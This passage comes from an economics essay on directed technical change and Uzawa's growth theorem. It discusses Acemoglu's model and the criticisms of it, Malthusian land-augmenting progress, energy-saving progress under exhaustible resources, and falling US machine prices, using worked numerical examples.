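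In his lecture slides, Acemoglu covers the cases in between with a parameter for how much a field's own past inventions help its research compared with those in the other field. The parameter is one if only the field's own inventions help, and zero if both fields' inventions help equally. In a version where capital grows at a fixed rate, a balanced path can exist only if the parameter is one. At any lower value, labor-augmenting inventions also make research on capital more productive, and this effect builds up as A grows.

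It may build up slowly, though. With a parameter of 0.8, equal initial stocks of both technologies and initial growth of 2 percent a year, A would take about 130 years to grow tenfold, by which time the break-even capital share would have fallen from 50 to 39 percent. If capital's actual share were one third, scientists would ignore the capital field for about two centuries. With a parameter of zero, they would return to it after about 40 years. Slightly imperfect spillovers therefore rule out a permanent balanced path, but the economy can stay very close to one for a long time.

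The strong spillovers within each field that make purely labor-augmenting progress possible can also make the economy unstable when σ is above one. Acemoglu finds that when both inputs are in fixed supply, the economy is stable only if σ is below one divided by this parameter. The limit is 1.25 when the parameter is 0.8, and it falls to one when the parameter is one.

Nordhaus had complained that labor-augmenting progress in the older theory never ran into diminishing returns. Acemoglu replies that his result still holds if doubling the number of scientists less than doubles the discoveries made in a given year. But if past inventions helped later research less than proportionally, steady growth of any kind would be impossible, including purely labor-augmenting balanced growth. He cites studies of patent citations that found substantial spillovers from past research. These support his assumption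 of proportional spillovers only loosely, because spillovers can be substantial without being proportional.

The model also requires people to supply more machines whenever machines earn more than the long-run interest rate. Li, Bental and Tang (2025), in *Comment on Acemoglu “Labor- and Capital-augmenting technical change”*, argue that this is why capital-augmenting progress stops instead of just slowing down. When the return on machines rises, people save and add more machines until the return falls back, so inventors never face a lasting rise in the price of capital. Wages can rise forever because nobody can turn saved output into workers. If people consumed all output and the number of machines stayed fixed, wages and machine rentals would both rise, the 100 scientists would split evenly between the two technologies, and each technology would improve by 1 percent a year.

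Exogenous growth in the stock of machines is not enough to stabilize factor shares. Acemoglu's textbook has a version that assumes such growth, and Li (2016) proved that its result holds only for one exact number of scientists. If the stock of machines grows by 3 percent a year and scientists raise A by 2 percent, effective capital keeps outgrowing effective labor and the factor shares never settle.

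### Errors in the proofs

Li and colleagues also found an error in a lemma that Acemoglu used to prove several results in the published article. The lemma concerns the relative value of the two kinds of patents. A patent is worth the discounted sum of its future profits, so the relative value is one sum divided by the other. Acemoglu instead divided one patent's profits by the other's at each date and added up the ratios. If both patents earned a dollar a year forever, their relative value would be one, but the sum of the yearly ratios would be infinite. Taken literally, the lemma implies that every scientist would work in the capital field, whatever capital's share was.

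Li and colleagues reprove the affected results without the lemma, so the main result holds despite the error. As long as people invest, a balanced growth path exists, net progress along it is purely labor-augmenting, and with σ below one the economy has no other kind of long-run outcome.

The correct calculation changes the break-even point, the capital share at which scientists are indifferent between the two fields. With growth of 2 percent and interest of 5 percent, the profit on a labor patent stays constant, because new labor-made goods compete for workers as fast as wages rise. Such a patent is worth 20 times its current annual profit. The profit on a capital patent grows by 2 percent a year along with the stock of machines, so that patent is worth about 33 times its current annual profit. The break-even capital share is therefore 37.5 percent. The 2000 working paper put it at 50 percent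 because it used the same multiple for both patents.

Li and colleagues also conclude that a tax on capital-augmenting research would end up benefiting the owners of capital. Suppose obsolescence keeps some scientists in each field, and the government takes 20 percent of what scientists in the capital field earn. Fewer would work there unless capital's share rose, say from 50 to 56 percent, to make the fields equally attractive again. Growth and its direction would stay the same.

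Li and colleagues' more ambitious criticism concerns stability. Acemoglu assumes that scientists move between fields instantly, so pay is equal whenever both fields are active. Li and colleagues let scientists move gradually toward the better-paid field and assume, as the published article does, that crowding makes scientists less productive. They conclude that the balanced path is "saddle-path stable" even when σ is above one, but concede that Acemoglu's original stability results hold if pay is always equal.

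This conclusion depends on what "saddle-path stable" means. An economy that starts anywhere near its balanced path should be able to reach it, with consumption jumping at once to the right level. Capital, technology and the number of scientists in each field cannot jump, which gives the model three variables that move gradually, so a unique path back requires exactly three directions in which the economy converges. In an earlier version of the criticism, *Comment on “Labor- and Capital-augmenting technical change”*, Bental, Li and Tang (2022) show that there are either two or four such directions when σ is above one. With two, an economy slightly off its balanced path will generally not return to it. With four, many paths lead back and the model does not determine which one people take. For σ below one, they could not establish whether there is one such direction or three, so their argument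 does not settle that case either.

Economic reasoning leads to the same conclusion. Suppose σ is above one and B is slightly too high. Capital's share is then also too high, and scientists begin to move into the capital field. Crowding discourages some of them, but as long as the field has more scientists than it needs to replace obsolete goods, B and capital's share keep rising. Slow movement and crowding delay the departure from the balanced path but don't reverse it. This criticism therefore does not overturn Acemoglu's condition that σ be below one, at least for an economy with obsolescence.

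### Inventors without patents

Irmen and Tabaković drop the condition on σ by changing how firms pay for research. In their economy, competitive firms perform many small tasks, some with machines and some with workers. For each task, a firm can spend output to raise the productivity of the machine or worker that performs it. The improvement belongs to the firm for one period and then becomes public. Machine owners and workers receive slightly less than the marginal product of their inputs, and the difference pays for the research.

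A firm invests in a machine's productivity until the last dollar spent saves a dollar of rental. If rentals rise relative to wages, it invests more in the productivity of machines and less in that of workers. The direction of progress therefore depends on the relative price r/w, whereas in Acemoglu's model it depends on relative incomes, rK/wL. Market size doesn't affect the direction here because a firm with twice as many tasks saves twice as much but must also pay for twice as many improvements. In Acemoglu's model, an inventor pays once for an idea and sells it to the whole market.

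This makes the balanced path stable whether σ is above or below one. If effective capital becomes scarce, its rental price rises relative to wages, firms make their machines more productive, and the scarcity eases. In Acemoglu's model with σ above one, the same scarcity would lower capital's share, and scientists would move out of capital-augmenting research.

In the long run, progress is again purely labor-augmenting. Firms still improve their machines, but only enough to offset knowledge that becomes obsolete. If 5 percent of that knowledge becomes obsolete each period, firms raise the productivity of machines by 5.3 percent, which returns it to its previous level.

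As evidence of how inventors respond, Acemoglu cites Walker Hanlon's study of the British cotton industry during the American Civil War, which cut off much of Britain's supply of American cotton. Indian cotton was relatively abundant but harder to prepare for spinning. Inventors produced a flurry of new spinning patents that seem to have been aimed at Indian cotton, whose relative price then rose despite its abundance. If they had followed relative prices alone, they would have tried to economize on American cotton instead. Hanlon estimated that σ between the two kinds of cotton was above one, in which case Acemoglu's theory predicts inventions for the abundant input. The episode favors the theory in which market size matters, although two similar raw materials in one industry are very different from capital and labor in a whole economy.

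Irmen and Tabaković change how firms pay for research, which removes the condition on σ, but their model still requires proportional spillovers within each field. A firm that improves its machines raises their productivity by some percentage of the level it inherited, and past improvements in worker productivity do not help it do so.

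## A farming economy where people multiply and land does not

Uzawa's theorem singles out labor only because capital grows along with output and labor does not. In farming economies before the Industrial Revolution, land did not grow with output, but labor may have. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that better living standards make the population grow until the gain is gone.

*From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era* sets out the few simple equations that most empirical studies of the idea use. With given technology, a larger population lowers the real wage. A higher wage raises the birth rate (the preventive check) and lowers the death rate (the positive check). The two checks pull the wage back toward the level at which births and deaths balance.

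### The theorem with the roles reversed

Li and Huang put this mechanism into a growth model with two inputs, land T and labor L. Output is F(T, L; t), again with constant returns to scale. Land grows at a rate τ that does not depend on output, and the growth rate of the population rises with income per head.

On a balanced growth path, the population grows at a constant rate. Each rate of population growth goes with only one level of income per head, so income per head must be constant too. Output and population therefore grow at the same rate, g. Scaling up the economy of date 0, as in the original proof, now gives

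Y = F(e^((g−τ)t)T, L; 0)

Only land has a multiplier. If output and population grow by 0.5 percent a year and farmland by 0.2 percent, the multiplier on land has to grow by 0.3 percent. Each bushel of grain then takes as much labor as before but less land each year.

Li and Huang let land grow because farmers brought new land into use before the Industrial Revolution. The result holds as long as land grows more slowly than output.

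### A path for population, wages and rent

In Ashraf and Galor's model (*Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, 2011), each child has a single parent, and parents spend a fixed fraction of their income on children. The number of surviving children is therefore proportional to income. If we choose units so that an adult with an income of 1 has one surviving child, the next generation's workforce equals this generation's output.

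Suppose there are 100 acres and 100 workers, the elasticity of substitution between land and labor is 0.5, and output is initially 100. A new method of farming then doubles the effective amount of land. In the table, the wage is the marginal product of a worker and the rent is the marginal product of an acre. Families receive both wages and rent, as Ashraf and Galor assume.

| Generation | Workers | Income per worker | Wage | Rent per acre |
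|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new method | 100 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 100 | 1.33 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 133 | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 160 | 1.11 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 178 | 1.06 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Long run | 200 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

At first, the invention raises wages and slightly lowers rents, because effective land has become abundant and σ is below one. The population then grows until there are twice as many people on the same acres, the wage is back where it started, and rent per acre is twice its original level.

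If methods instead improve by 10 percent every generation, population and rent per acre eventually grow by 10 percent a generation too. Income per worker then stays at 1.10 and the wage at about 0.61, so people do not get richer over time. They are still slightly better off than they would be without progress, because the population grows only if parents can afford more than one child each.

Labor-augmenting progress cannot sustain growth in this economy. If the multiplier on labor rises by 10 percent every generation, the population is 56 percent larger after ten generations and 84 percent larger after twenty, and it can never more than double. Effective labor becomes so abundant that the wage falls from 0.50 to 0.08 over the twenty generations, while rent per acre rises to 1.71. Families survive only because they also receive the rent. If a separate class of landowners kept the rent and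 population followed wages, the population would shrink.

The difference between the two kinds of progress again disappears when σ is one. Ashraf and Galor use a Cobb-Douglas function, so the technology term they attach to land could just as well be attached to labor. Their study can therefore test whether population absorbed the gains from technology, but not whether inventions augmented land.

### Did richer technology mean richer people?

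Ashraf and Galor compared countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. If Malthus was right, countries with better technology or more fertile land should have had denser populations but not higher incomes.

The main difficulty is that causation could also run the other way, since more people may produce more inventions. Ashraf and Galor therefore used the number of years since a region took up farming as a stand-in for its technology. An early start allowed a class of people to emerge who did not produce food and could develop writing, crafts and science. In the year 1000, countries with a 1 percent longer history of farming scored 0.37 percent higher on an index of communications technology and 0.38 percent higher on one for transport, which is consistent with this account.

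Across 147 countries in the year 1500, population density was 1.09 percent higher where the history of farming was 1 percent longer, and 0.58 percent higher where land was 1 percent more productive. These estimates control for latitude, access to water and differences between continents.

Some unknown advantage might still have caused both early farming and dense settlement, so Ashraf and Galor used the number of wild plant and animal species that prehistoric people could domesticate in each region. These species made early farming more likely but should have had little direct effect on population thousands of years later, once crops and livestock had spread. When Ashraf and Galor used only the differences in farming history predicted by the number of species, they estimated an effect on density of 2.08 percent in 96 countries, up from 1.39 percent without this step.

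Income data for 1500 exist for only 31 countries. Among them, the effects on density and income were very different:

| Effect in 1500 of 1 percent more | Population density | Income per head |
|---|---|---|
| Years since the start of farming | +1.34% | +0.16% |
| Land productivity | +0.58% | +0.04% |

Neither effect on income was statistically distinguishable from zero, but with so few countries, a small estimate does not rule out a moderate effect. Given the standard errors, the effect of farming history could plausibly be as high as 0.43 percent on income and as low as 0.17 percent on density. The comparison for land is more convincing because the plausible ranges do not overlap. The effect of land is at most about 0.09 percent on income and at least 0.27 percent on density. There were also too few income figures to repeat the test with domesticable species.

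The incomes are estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison. If he had filled gaps in the record by assuming that everyone lived near subsistence, the test would be circular. Maddison indicated that he had not. Ashraf and Galor also gave less weight to countries that shared an identical income figure, and the effects on income remained small.

Countries whose technology advanced more between 1000 BCE and the year 1 had larger increases in population density over the following thousand years, while their incomes changed little. Because this comparison uses changes within countries, permanent differences between them are less likely to explain the results.

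Even if the theory is right about the long run, wages could take a long time to return to subsistence. Suppose that 10 percent more people lower wages by 5 percent, and that a 10 percent higher wage adds 0.1 percentage points to annual population growth. Half of the wage gain from an invention would then remain after about 140 years. *The big challenges in modeling human and environmental well-being* notes that climate, migration, disease and war often kept early populations far from equilibrium. The Malthusian balanced path is therefore a better guide to differences that built up over millennia than to the living standards of any one generation.

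There is good evidence overall for the premise of Li and Huang's theorem, that population followed output. The theorem then implies that technical progress was land-augmenting in the long run, though not every invention had to be aimed at land. A better plow might save a farmer's time, but if families used that time to feed more children on the same land, the long-run record would look like land-augmenting progress.

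### One formula for both economies

Li and Bental (2023), in *What determines the Direction of Technological Progress?*, propose a formula that covers both Uzawa's economy and the Malthusian one. They argue that a higher price for an input encourages people to economize on it but also to supply more of it. Li and Bental (2019), in *A Generalized Growth Model and the Direction of Technological Progress*, give the example of oil. After the price rise of 1973, American carmakers roughly doubled fuel economy between 1975 and 1985. But high prices also led to a search for new sources such as shale oil, which eventually brought prices down and weakened the incentive to save fuel.

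Let K and L be any two inputs, with multipliers B and A that grow at the rates b and a. K grows at the rate k and L at the rate n. Li and Bental define an input's supply elasticity, ε, as its growth rate divided by the growth rate of its price. The formula then takes four steps:

1. On a balanced path, the effective inputs BK and AL grow equally fast, so b + k = a + n.
2. The price of K grows at the rate b and the price of L at the rate a.
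3. The supply elasticities are therefore ε_K = k/b and ε_L = n/a.
4. Replacing k with ε_K × b and n with ε_L × a in the first line gives b(1 + ε_K) = a(1 + ε_L).

Dividing both sides gives

b/a = (1 + ε_L)/(1 + ε_K)

Step 2 holds because, as in Acemoglu's model, what a unit of each effective input earns is constant on a balanced path.

If both inputs are fixed, both elasticities are zero and the two multipliers grow at the same rate. In Uzawa's economy, capital grows although the return on it does not rise, so ε_K is infinite. As long as ε_L is finite, b/a is zero and progress is purely labor-augmenting. In the Malthusian economy, the population grows although wages do not rise, so ε_L is infinite. With land in place of capital, all progress augments land. If both elasticities were infinite, the formula would have no definite value, but neither multiplier would grow. The economy could expand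 just by accumulating both inputs.

Li and Bental also consider inputs that people can produce only at rising cost. Suppose that land grows half as fast as output because each new field is harder to clear, and population grows 80 percent as fast as output. The supply elasticities are then 1 for land and 4 for labor, so the formula gives b/a = 5/2. If output grows by 1 percent a year, land and its multiplier each grow by 0.5 percent, while population grows by 0.8 percent and its multiplier by 0.2 percent. Technical change therefore augments both inputs, and the economy is only partly Malthusian because income per head rises by 0.2 percent a year.

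The formula depends on constant returns to scale. Li and Bental have a longer version for cases where doubling an input does not double its effective amount. Suppose that 10 percent more people supply only about 8 percent more effective labor, perhaps because the additional workers are less skilled. Then even if population grows as fast as output, effective labor grows more slowly unless technology raises it. If land is fixed and output and population both grow by 1 percent a year, the multiplier on land has to grow by 1 percent a year and the one on labor by 0.2 percent. Technical progress can therefore augment an input even when its supply elasticity is infinite.

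### What the formula explains

Li and Bental conclude that the supply elasticities determine the long-run direction of technical change, and that relative prices and market size matter only in the short run. But they measure the elasticities along the growth path, which makes the formula close to an accounting identity. Output grows at the same rate g as each effective input, so b + k = g. Therefore 1 + ε_K = g/b, and similarly 1 + ε_L = g/a. Dividing g/a by g/b gives b/a, whatever caused the growth.

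For example, suppose a workforce grows by 1 percent a year regardless of wages, so its supply is perfectly inelastic in the usual sense. If labor-augmenting progress raises wages by 2 percent a year, Li and Bental's elasticity is 0.5. If faster progress raises wages by 4 percent a year, the elasticity drops to 0.25, although nobody's willingness to work or have children has changed. In this case the elasticity is a result of technical change, so it cannot explain that change.

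Li and Bental acknowledge that their definition differs from the usual one and that the elasticities depend on the rest of the model. They still assign an elasticity of zero to any input whose supply is set outside the model. By their own definition, the elasticity is zero only if the input's quantity is constant, and the workforce in the example is growing.

The formula yields predictions when combined with a rule for how each input accumulates. In the intermediate example, we could calculate that land's multiplier grows 2.5 times as fast as labor's without knowing any prices, because we knew how quickly land and population grow relative to output. The useful evidence is therefore whether clearing more land becomes more expensive, or whether families have more children when they become richer. Li and Bental show that Uzawa's and Malthus's economies are two ends of a range, and that the accumulation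 rules determine where an economy lies on it.

The formula comes from working papers, and the general version assumes that the economy is already on a balanced path. In the 2023 paper, Li and Bental add inventors like those in Acemoglu's work and show that a balanced path exists, but they could not prove that an economy starting nearby would return to it.

### After the Industrial Revolution

According to Ashraf and Galor, income per head has risen about tenfold in the past two centuries, or a little over 1 percent a year. Under the Malthusian rule, population growth would have absorbed such a gain. Instead, birth rates eventually fell as people became richer. Labor stopped growing in proportion to output, and land became less important relative to machines and buildings, which people can produce from output.

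In the 2019 paper, Li and Bental suggest that changing supply elasticities may have caused the Industrial Revolution. This is hard to establish with elasticities measured on the growth path. If population grows by 1 percent a year, labor's elasticity is infinite when wages are flat and one when wages also grow by 1 percent. A fall in the elasticity could therefore just restate the fact that wages began to rise. The change in birth rates is better evidence, since it shows that families responded differently to income. Li and Bental concede that economists have not fully explained how the elasticities changed. They credit the economist Oded Galor's theory of long-run growth with explaining the change for labor, but not the shift from land to capital.

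Land is still scarce, and steady growth still requires a multiplier on it as well as on labor. But land now matters much less for total output. Casey and Horii cite an estimate that about 5 percent of US income goes to land. If output is growing by 3 percent a year and the multiplier on land stops growing, output growth immediately falls by only about 0.15 percentage points. If land's share were one half, as at the start of the farming example, growth would fall by 1.5 percentage points.

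Under the theorem, labor needed a multiplier only after population stopped following output. Which input is scarce can change over time, whether the input is computer chips or workers.

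## An economy that runs on capital and scarce energy

Farmland is still there after the harvest, but people can burn a barrel of oil only once. An economy that depends on oil has an input whose use must eventually shrink, whereas land and labor can at least stay constant. Di Maria and Valente (2008), in *Hicks meets Hotelling*, worked out what inventors would do in such an economy. They took Acemoglu's model and replaced its workers with a resource that comes out of a finite stock:

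Y = F(BK, MR)

R is the amount of the resource the economy uses each year, and M is its multiplier. As in Acemoglu's model, inventors earn their income from patents and choose which multiplier to raise. Di Maria and Valente find that M grows and B does not on any balanced growth path. Some scientists still work on technologies for capital, but only to replace those that become obsolete.

### The oil price in place of the wage

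The title refers to the economists John Hicks and Harold Hotelling. Hicks argued in 1932 that inventors economize on inputs that become more expensive. Hotelling worked out in 1931 how the price of an exhaustible resource changes over time.

Suppose oil costs nothing to extract and the interest rate is 4 percent. An owner can sell a barrel now and invest the money, or leave the barrel in the ground. If owners expected the price to rise by less than 4 percent a year, they would all sell immediately, and if they expected it to rise by more, nobody would sell. Oil comes to market every year only if its price rises at exactly the interest rate, r.

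The direction of technical change follows in three steps:

1. The price of oil grows at the rate r.
2. A unit of effective oil costs the oil price divided by M. This cost is constant on a balanced path, so M also grows at the rate r.
3. The return on a machine is constant, and so is the price of effective capital, so B does not grow.

How quickly people use up the oil depends on their impatience, ρ. In the main version of the model, r = g + ρ, where g is the growth rate of output, and oil use falls at the rate ρ. If g and ρ are both 2 percent, M grows by 4 percent a year while oil use falls by 2 percent. After 35 years, the economy produces about twice as much with half the oil, so output per barrel is about four times as high. Because oil use keeps falling at this rate, a stock of fifty times the first year's use would never run out.

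These numbers agree with Uzawa's theorem for several inputs, in which each input's multiplier grows at output's growth rate minus that input's growth rate. For a constant workforce, the multiplier would grow at 2 percent. For oil it grows at 2 − (−2), or 4 percent, so progress must be faster for a shrinking input than for a constant one.

Di Maria and Valente present the result as an example of Hicks's principle, but a rising oil price alone would not keep inventors working on ways to save oil. As in Acemoglu's economy, patent income depends on price times quantity. Oil use falls by 2 percent a year, which shrinks the market for oil-saving inventions, while the price of oil rises by 4 percent. Total spending on oil therefore grows by 2 percent a year, as fast as capital's income, so inventors have no reason to switch away from oil-saving inventions.

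### What the result needs from σ

The three steps above do not depend on how people save or how inventors make discoveries, but they do assume that the economy is on a balanced path. Di Maria and Valente need an elasticity of substitution σ below one to show that only one such path exists and that an economy starting nearby would reach it. They warn that if σ is above one, there may be several long-run outcomes, including some with lasting capital-augmenting progress.

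When σ is below one, the direction of progress also matters more here than in an economy of capital and labor. At σ = 0.5 and equal weights, output can never exceed twice the amount of effective oil. If all progress augmented capital, this ceiling would fall with oil use, halving every 35 years. In an economy of capital and labor with a constant workforce, the corresponding ceiling would stay constant.

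When σ = 1, any general improvement counts as resource-augmenting. Many earlier models of growth with exhaustible resources assumed σ = 1 or put a multiplier directly on the resource. Critics could object that these models were too optimistic, since inventors might work on augmenting capital instead. Di Maria and Valente conclude that their result answers this objection.

It explains only the direction of technical change, not whether that change is fast enough to sustain output. If research could raise M by only 1 percent a year and ρ were 2 percent, the interest rate would be 1 percent and output would shrink by 1 percent a year, even though all net progress augmented oil. Di Maria and Valente themselves state that consumption can be sustained only if M grows at a rate of at least ρ.

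The proof that an economy with a constant long-run interest rate must end up on a balanced path also has a gap, because it uses the same calculation of relative patent values that Li and colleagues found to be wrong in Acemoglu's article. The three steps do not use that calculation, so the claim about what balanced growth requires is unaffected.

Real economies also use labor. Di Maria and Valente conjectured that with all three inputs, technical progress would be zero for capital, positive for labor, and fastest for the exhaustible resource. The theorem that Casey and Horii later proved confirms that steady growth requires this pattern, but it does not show that inventors would choose it.

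### Measuring energy-saving progress

Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), in *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, looked for this kind of progress in American data. Their production function combines capital and labor into a bundle, and then combines the bundle with fossil energy E:

Y = F(AK^αL^(1−α), ME)

The multiplier M now represents energy-saving technology, and A represents technology that saves on the bundle of capital and labor. Because the bundle is Cobb-Douglas, the method cannot separate capital-augmenting from labor-augmenting progress.

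Nobody observes M directly, but firms' spending on energy contains information about it. If markets are competitive and F is a CES function with elasticity σ between energy and the bundle, then

M = (Y/E) × (s/γ)^(−σ/(1−σ))

where s is energy's share of income and γ is a constant that does not affect the growth of M. Output, energy use and energy's share all come from published statistics. A similar formula that uses labor's share gives A. The remaining unknown is σ.

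Suppose the price of energy doubles within a year while output and energy use stay the same, so energy's share doubles. The formula then implies very different changes in technology, depending on σ:

| σ | Implied change in energy-saving technology |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | −1.4% |
| 0.5 | −50% |
| 0.8 | −94% |

If firms could easily replace energy with machines and workers, they would have used much less of it after the price doubled. A high σ is consistent with unchanged energy use only if energy suddenly became far less productive.

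Hassler and colleagues estimate σ by assuming that technology does not jump from year to year and finding the value that makes both series as smooth as possible. *Energy-Saving Technical Change* (2012), an early version of the study, put σ at 0.0044, with a standard error of 0.0127. At σ = 0.8, energy-saving technology would have had to improve by more than 50,000 percent between 1980 and 1998. The later work uses 0.02, which is still close to fixed proportions.

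Assuming that technology changes smoothly could have made the estimate misleading if technology actually changed abruptly. But Känzig and Williamson, in *Unraveling the drivers of energy-saving technical change*, used a different method and got almost the same estimate. Using quarterly data and only the changes in energy use that followed energy price shocks, they estimated σ at 0.026.

Even if σ is low within a year, it may be much higher over decades. Casey and Horii read the inconclusive evidence as suggesting that the long-run elasticity between capital and energy may be close to one. Hassler and colleagues attribute long-run flexibility to technical change. In their account, firms can hardly reduce the energy that their existing methods require, but inventors can develop methods that need less. If they are right, a long-run elasticity near one would partly result from the direction of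 technical progress, so it would not make that direction meaningless.

### Before and after 1973

With σ so close to zero, the adjustment for energy's share almost disappears, and M is nearly the same as output per unit of fossil energy. In the 2012 version, M grew by 0.15 percent a year from 1949 to 1973, or less than 4 percent in total. After the first oil shock, it grew by 2.44 percent a year and had more than doubled by 2009. Progress was faster from 1973 to 1981, when energy prices were rising, than from 1982 to 1998, when they were falling.

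The multiplier A grew by about 1.3 percent a year on average. It grew relatively quickly until about 1970, then slowed until the mid-1980s while energy-saving progress accelerated.

Känzig and Williamson also found a sharp acceleration in energy-saving technology in the 1970s, after adjusting for how intensively firms used their machines and workers. They conclude that neither changes in the mix of industries nor greater use of renewable energy can explain it. Still, M can rise without any new invention, for example when a factory replaces a wasteful boiler with an efficient model that has been on sale for years.

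### How much other progress did it cost?

Hassler and colleagues interpret the opposite movements of the two series as a trade-off. In their account, a fixed number of researchers can work either on saving energy or on saving capital and labor. The 2012 version estimated a relationship between the trend growth rates of the two technologies, in percent a year:

Growth of M = 2.26 − 1.23 × growth of A

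One more percentage point of energy-saving progress would therefore mean about 0.8 points less of the other kind. This tradeoff is a version of Kennedy's frontier, and its slope determines the long-run factor share, as in his theory. Energy would eventually receive about 45 percent of income.

That number makes it hard to believe that the estimate describes the choices firms faced. Energy's actual share was around 5 percent. At that share, an extra point of energy-saving progress cuts costs by 0.05 percent, while losing 0.8 points of other progress raises them by almost 0.8 percent. Firms would have had little reason to save energy in the 1970s unless they expected it to become many times more expensive.

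The later estimates imply that faster growth in M requires giving up much less growth in A. *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (2021), a follow-up by the same economists, uses the values from the published article. If all researchers work on capital and labor, A grows by 1.6 percent a year. Moving a tenth of them to energy raises the growth of M from zero to about 2.3 percent and lowers the growth of A by only about 0.15 points. Energy research is therefore worthwhile once energy's share reaches roughly 7 percent. The 2019 version of the study, *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity*, accordingly predicts a long-run energy share of a little below 10 percent, compared with 100 percent if inventors could not work on saving energy.

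There is better evidence that a trade-off exists than there is for its size. Hassler and colleagues' 2021 slides, *Finite Resources and the World Economy*, illustrate the trade-off with growth before, during and after the oil crisis. Much of the evidence therefore seems to come from one episode. That episode included recessions, which could have slowed the growth of A even if no researcher had changed fields.

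Känzig and Williamson provide separate evidence that a jump in energy prices encourages energy-saving innovation after a delay and crowds out other innovation. But they find that an improvement in capital- and labor-saving technology does not significantly reduce energy-saving progress, though it would if the two kinds of innovation always competed for the same researchers. Energy price shocks account for only about a third of the variation in energy-saving technology over eight years. Most of the rest comes from improvements that neither energy prices nor general technical progress explains, which may include the effects of government efficiency programs. High prices were therefore only one reason for the change in direction, though probably an important one in the 1970s.

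### A weak test of the theorem

American data show rapid technical progress that augmented energy, an input other than capital or labor. The data also fit the theorem's arithmetic. Until 1973, energy use per worker rose about as fast as output per worker, so steady growth did not require a multiplier on energy. After that, energy use per worker fell while output per worker kept rising, and a multiplier on energy appeared.

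However, this fit is close to automatic. When σ is near zero, the method measures energy-saving technology, M, as output divided by energy use. M then grows at output's growth rate minus energy's, as the theorem requires, and would do so even if growth were unsteady. The informative findings are the low σ and the timing. The economy kept growing with less energy per unit of output, when energy use could instead have slowed because growth stopped.

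The theorem also concerns a single balanced path, and growth is not balanced when energy-saving progress accelerates from 0.15 to 2.44 percent a year. Hassler and colleagues treat the postwar decades as a transition. Their follow-up simulates an economy that begins with plenty of oil relative to its capital. Researchers in that economy at first concentrate on capital and labor, and oil use rises for 46 years before falling. Energy-saving technology grows about 1.5 percentage points faster than output only in the long run, when it offsets a 1.5 percent annual decline in oil use.

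An AI laboratory could go through a similar transition. As long as its supply of chips grows as fast as its research output, it can keep growing without compute-augmenting progress, just as the United States grew until 1973 with almost no energy-saving progress. Knowing that chips will eventually be scarce would not be enough to predict what its researchers work on before then.

Oil prices have not followed Hotelling's rule closely enough to provide a steady signal either. American fossil fuel prices rose by an average of 1.3 percent a year after inflation between 1949 and 2018, not far below the real interest rate, which averaged about 1.7 percent between 1949 and 2012. But fossil fuel prices fell before 1973 and swung widely afterwards. The price of oil has shown no clear trend over a century and a half.

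Energy is also partly accumulable. Higher prices lead to more drilling, and people can use output to build wind turbines and solar panels. In an extension of their model, Hassler and colleagues add green energy that becomes more expensive to expand because it needs a fixed input such as land. With their numbers, green energy eventually grows half as fast as output, so the multiplier on energy needs to grow only half as fast as output too. If output grows by 2 percent a year, energy-saving progress of 1 percent a year is enough, compared with 3.5 percent with oil alone.

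## The United States since 1960: cheaper machines and steady growth

The American economy is also hard to reconcile with the original version of Uzawa's theorem, which has only capital and labor. Growth has been roughly steady, and most estimates of the elasticity of substitution σ between capital and labor are below one. But machines have become cheaper relative to consumer goods, which amounts to capital-augmenting progress. Under the theorem, any two of these facts can hold together, but not all three.

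### Growth, substitution and machine prices

Casey and Horii use American data from 1960 to 2020. Output per head grew by 1.93 percent a year and the population by 1.02 percent, so total output grew by 2.95 percent. Consumption, investment and capital per head grew at roughly the same rate as output per head. Labor received 62.5 percent of income on average.

Grossman and colleagues rely on a survey by Robert Chirinko, who judged that the evidence favored a value of σ between 0.4 and 0.6. Casey and Horii (2022), in *A Generalized Uzawa Growth Theorem and Capital-Augmenting Technological Change*, cite estimates of 0.6 from national time series and about 0.7 from firm-level data. The best-known exception is an estimate above one by Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, who used differences between countries in how fast investment goods became cheaper.

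Grossman and colleagues report that the price of investment goods relative to consumer goods fell by 2.0 percent a year between 1947 and 2013, and the relative price of equipment by 3.8 percent. Over the whole period, these are falls of 74 percent and 92 percent. Their price series adjusts for quality and builds on work by the economist Robert Gordon. Casey and Horii use the official national accounts and find a fall of only 0.8 percent a year since 1960.

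Cheaper machines count as capital-augmenting progress because economists usually measure capital by the output that went into it. If machines become cheaper by 0.8 percent a year, the output that bought one machine in 1960 would buy 1.6 equally good machines in 2020. A unit of capital then does the work of 1.6 earlier units, even if no machine has improved. Any improvement in the machines themselves adds to this, and the theorem applies to the total. The total could be zero if existing kinds of machines became less productive as fast as they became cheaper. If they became cheaper by 2 percent a year, they would have to lose 70 percent of their productivity over sixty years.

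To see how large the conflict is, suppose that capital and labor are the only inputs, that capital stays in constant proportion to output, and that labor's share starts at 62.5 percent. With a CES production function, capital's share is proportional to B^((σ−1)/σ), where B is the multiplier on capital. After sixty years, labor's share would be:

| σ | Machines 0.8% cheaper each year | Machines 2.0% cheaper each year |
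|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 77% | 89% |
| 0.6 | 73% | 83% |
| 0.7 | 69% | 78% |
| 0.9 | 64% | 67% |
| 1 | 62.5% | 62.5% |

Labor's share did not rise like this, but fluctuated until about 2000 and then fell. The conflict is serious at the usual estimates of σ, although it would be too small to notice with σ at 0.9 and the official prices. One could also assume that σ is exactly one, as many models with falling machine prices do, but that means rejecting most of the estimates.

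### Schooling that raises the demand for machines

Average schooling also rose steadily for Americans born between 1876 and 1982, as Grossman and colleagues show. They ask whether this could have kept growth balanced.

Schooling could not have done so just by making workers more productive. If schooling and labor combine into a single quantity called human capital, the economy still has only two inputs, so the original theorem applies.

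Schooling has to affect the demand for machines as well. Let s be the level of schooling, and let F_s, F_L and F_K be the marginal products of schooling, labor and capital. If factor shares are constant on a balanced growth path, then

(1 − σ) × γ = σ × (F_L/F_K) × ∂(F_s/F_L)/∂K × (change in s per year)

where γ is the total rate of capital-augmenting progress. When σ is below one, this progress pushes capital's share down, which is the effect on the left side. The right side is the opposing effect of schooling. If schooling is rising, the two can balance only if more capital raises the marginal product of schooling by a larger percentage than that of raw labor.

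Grossman and colleagues give a class of production functions with this property:

Y = F(D^p × BK, D^(−q) × AL)

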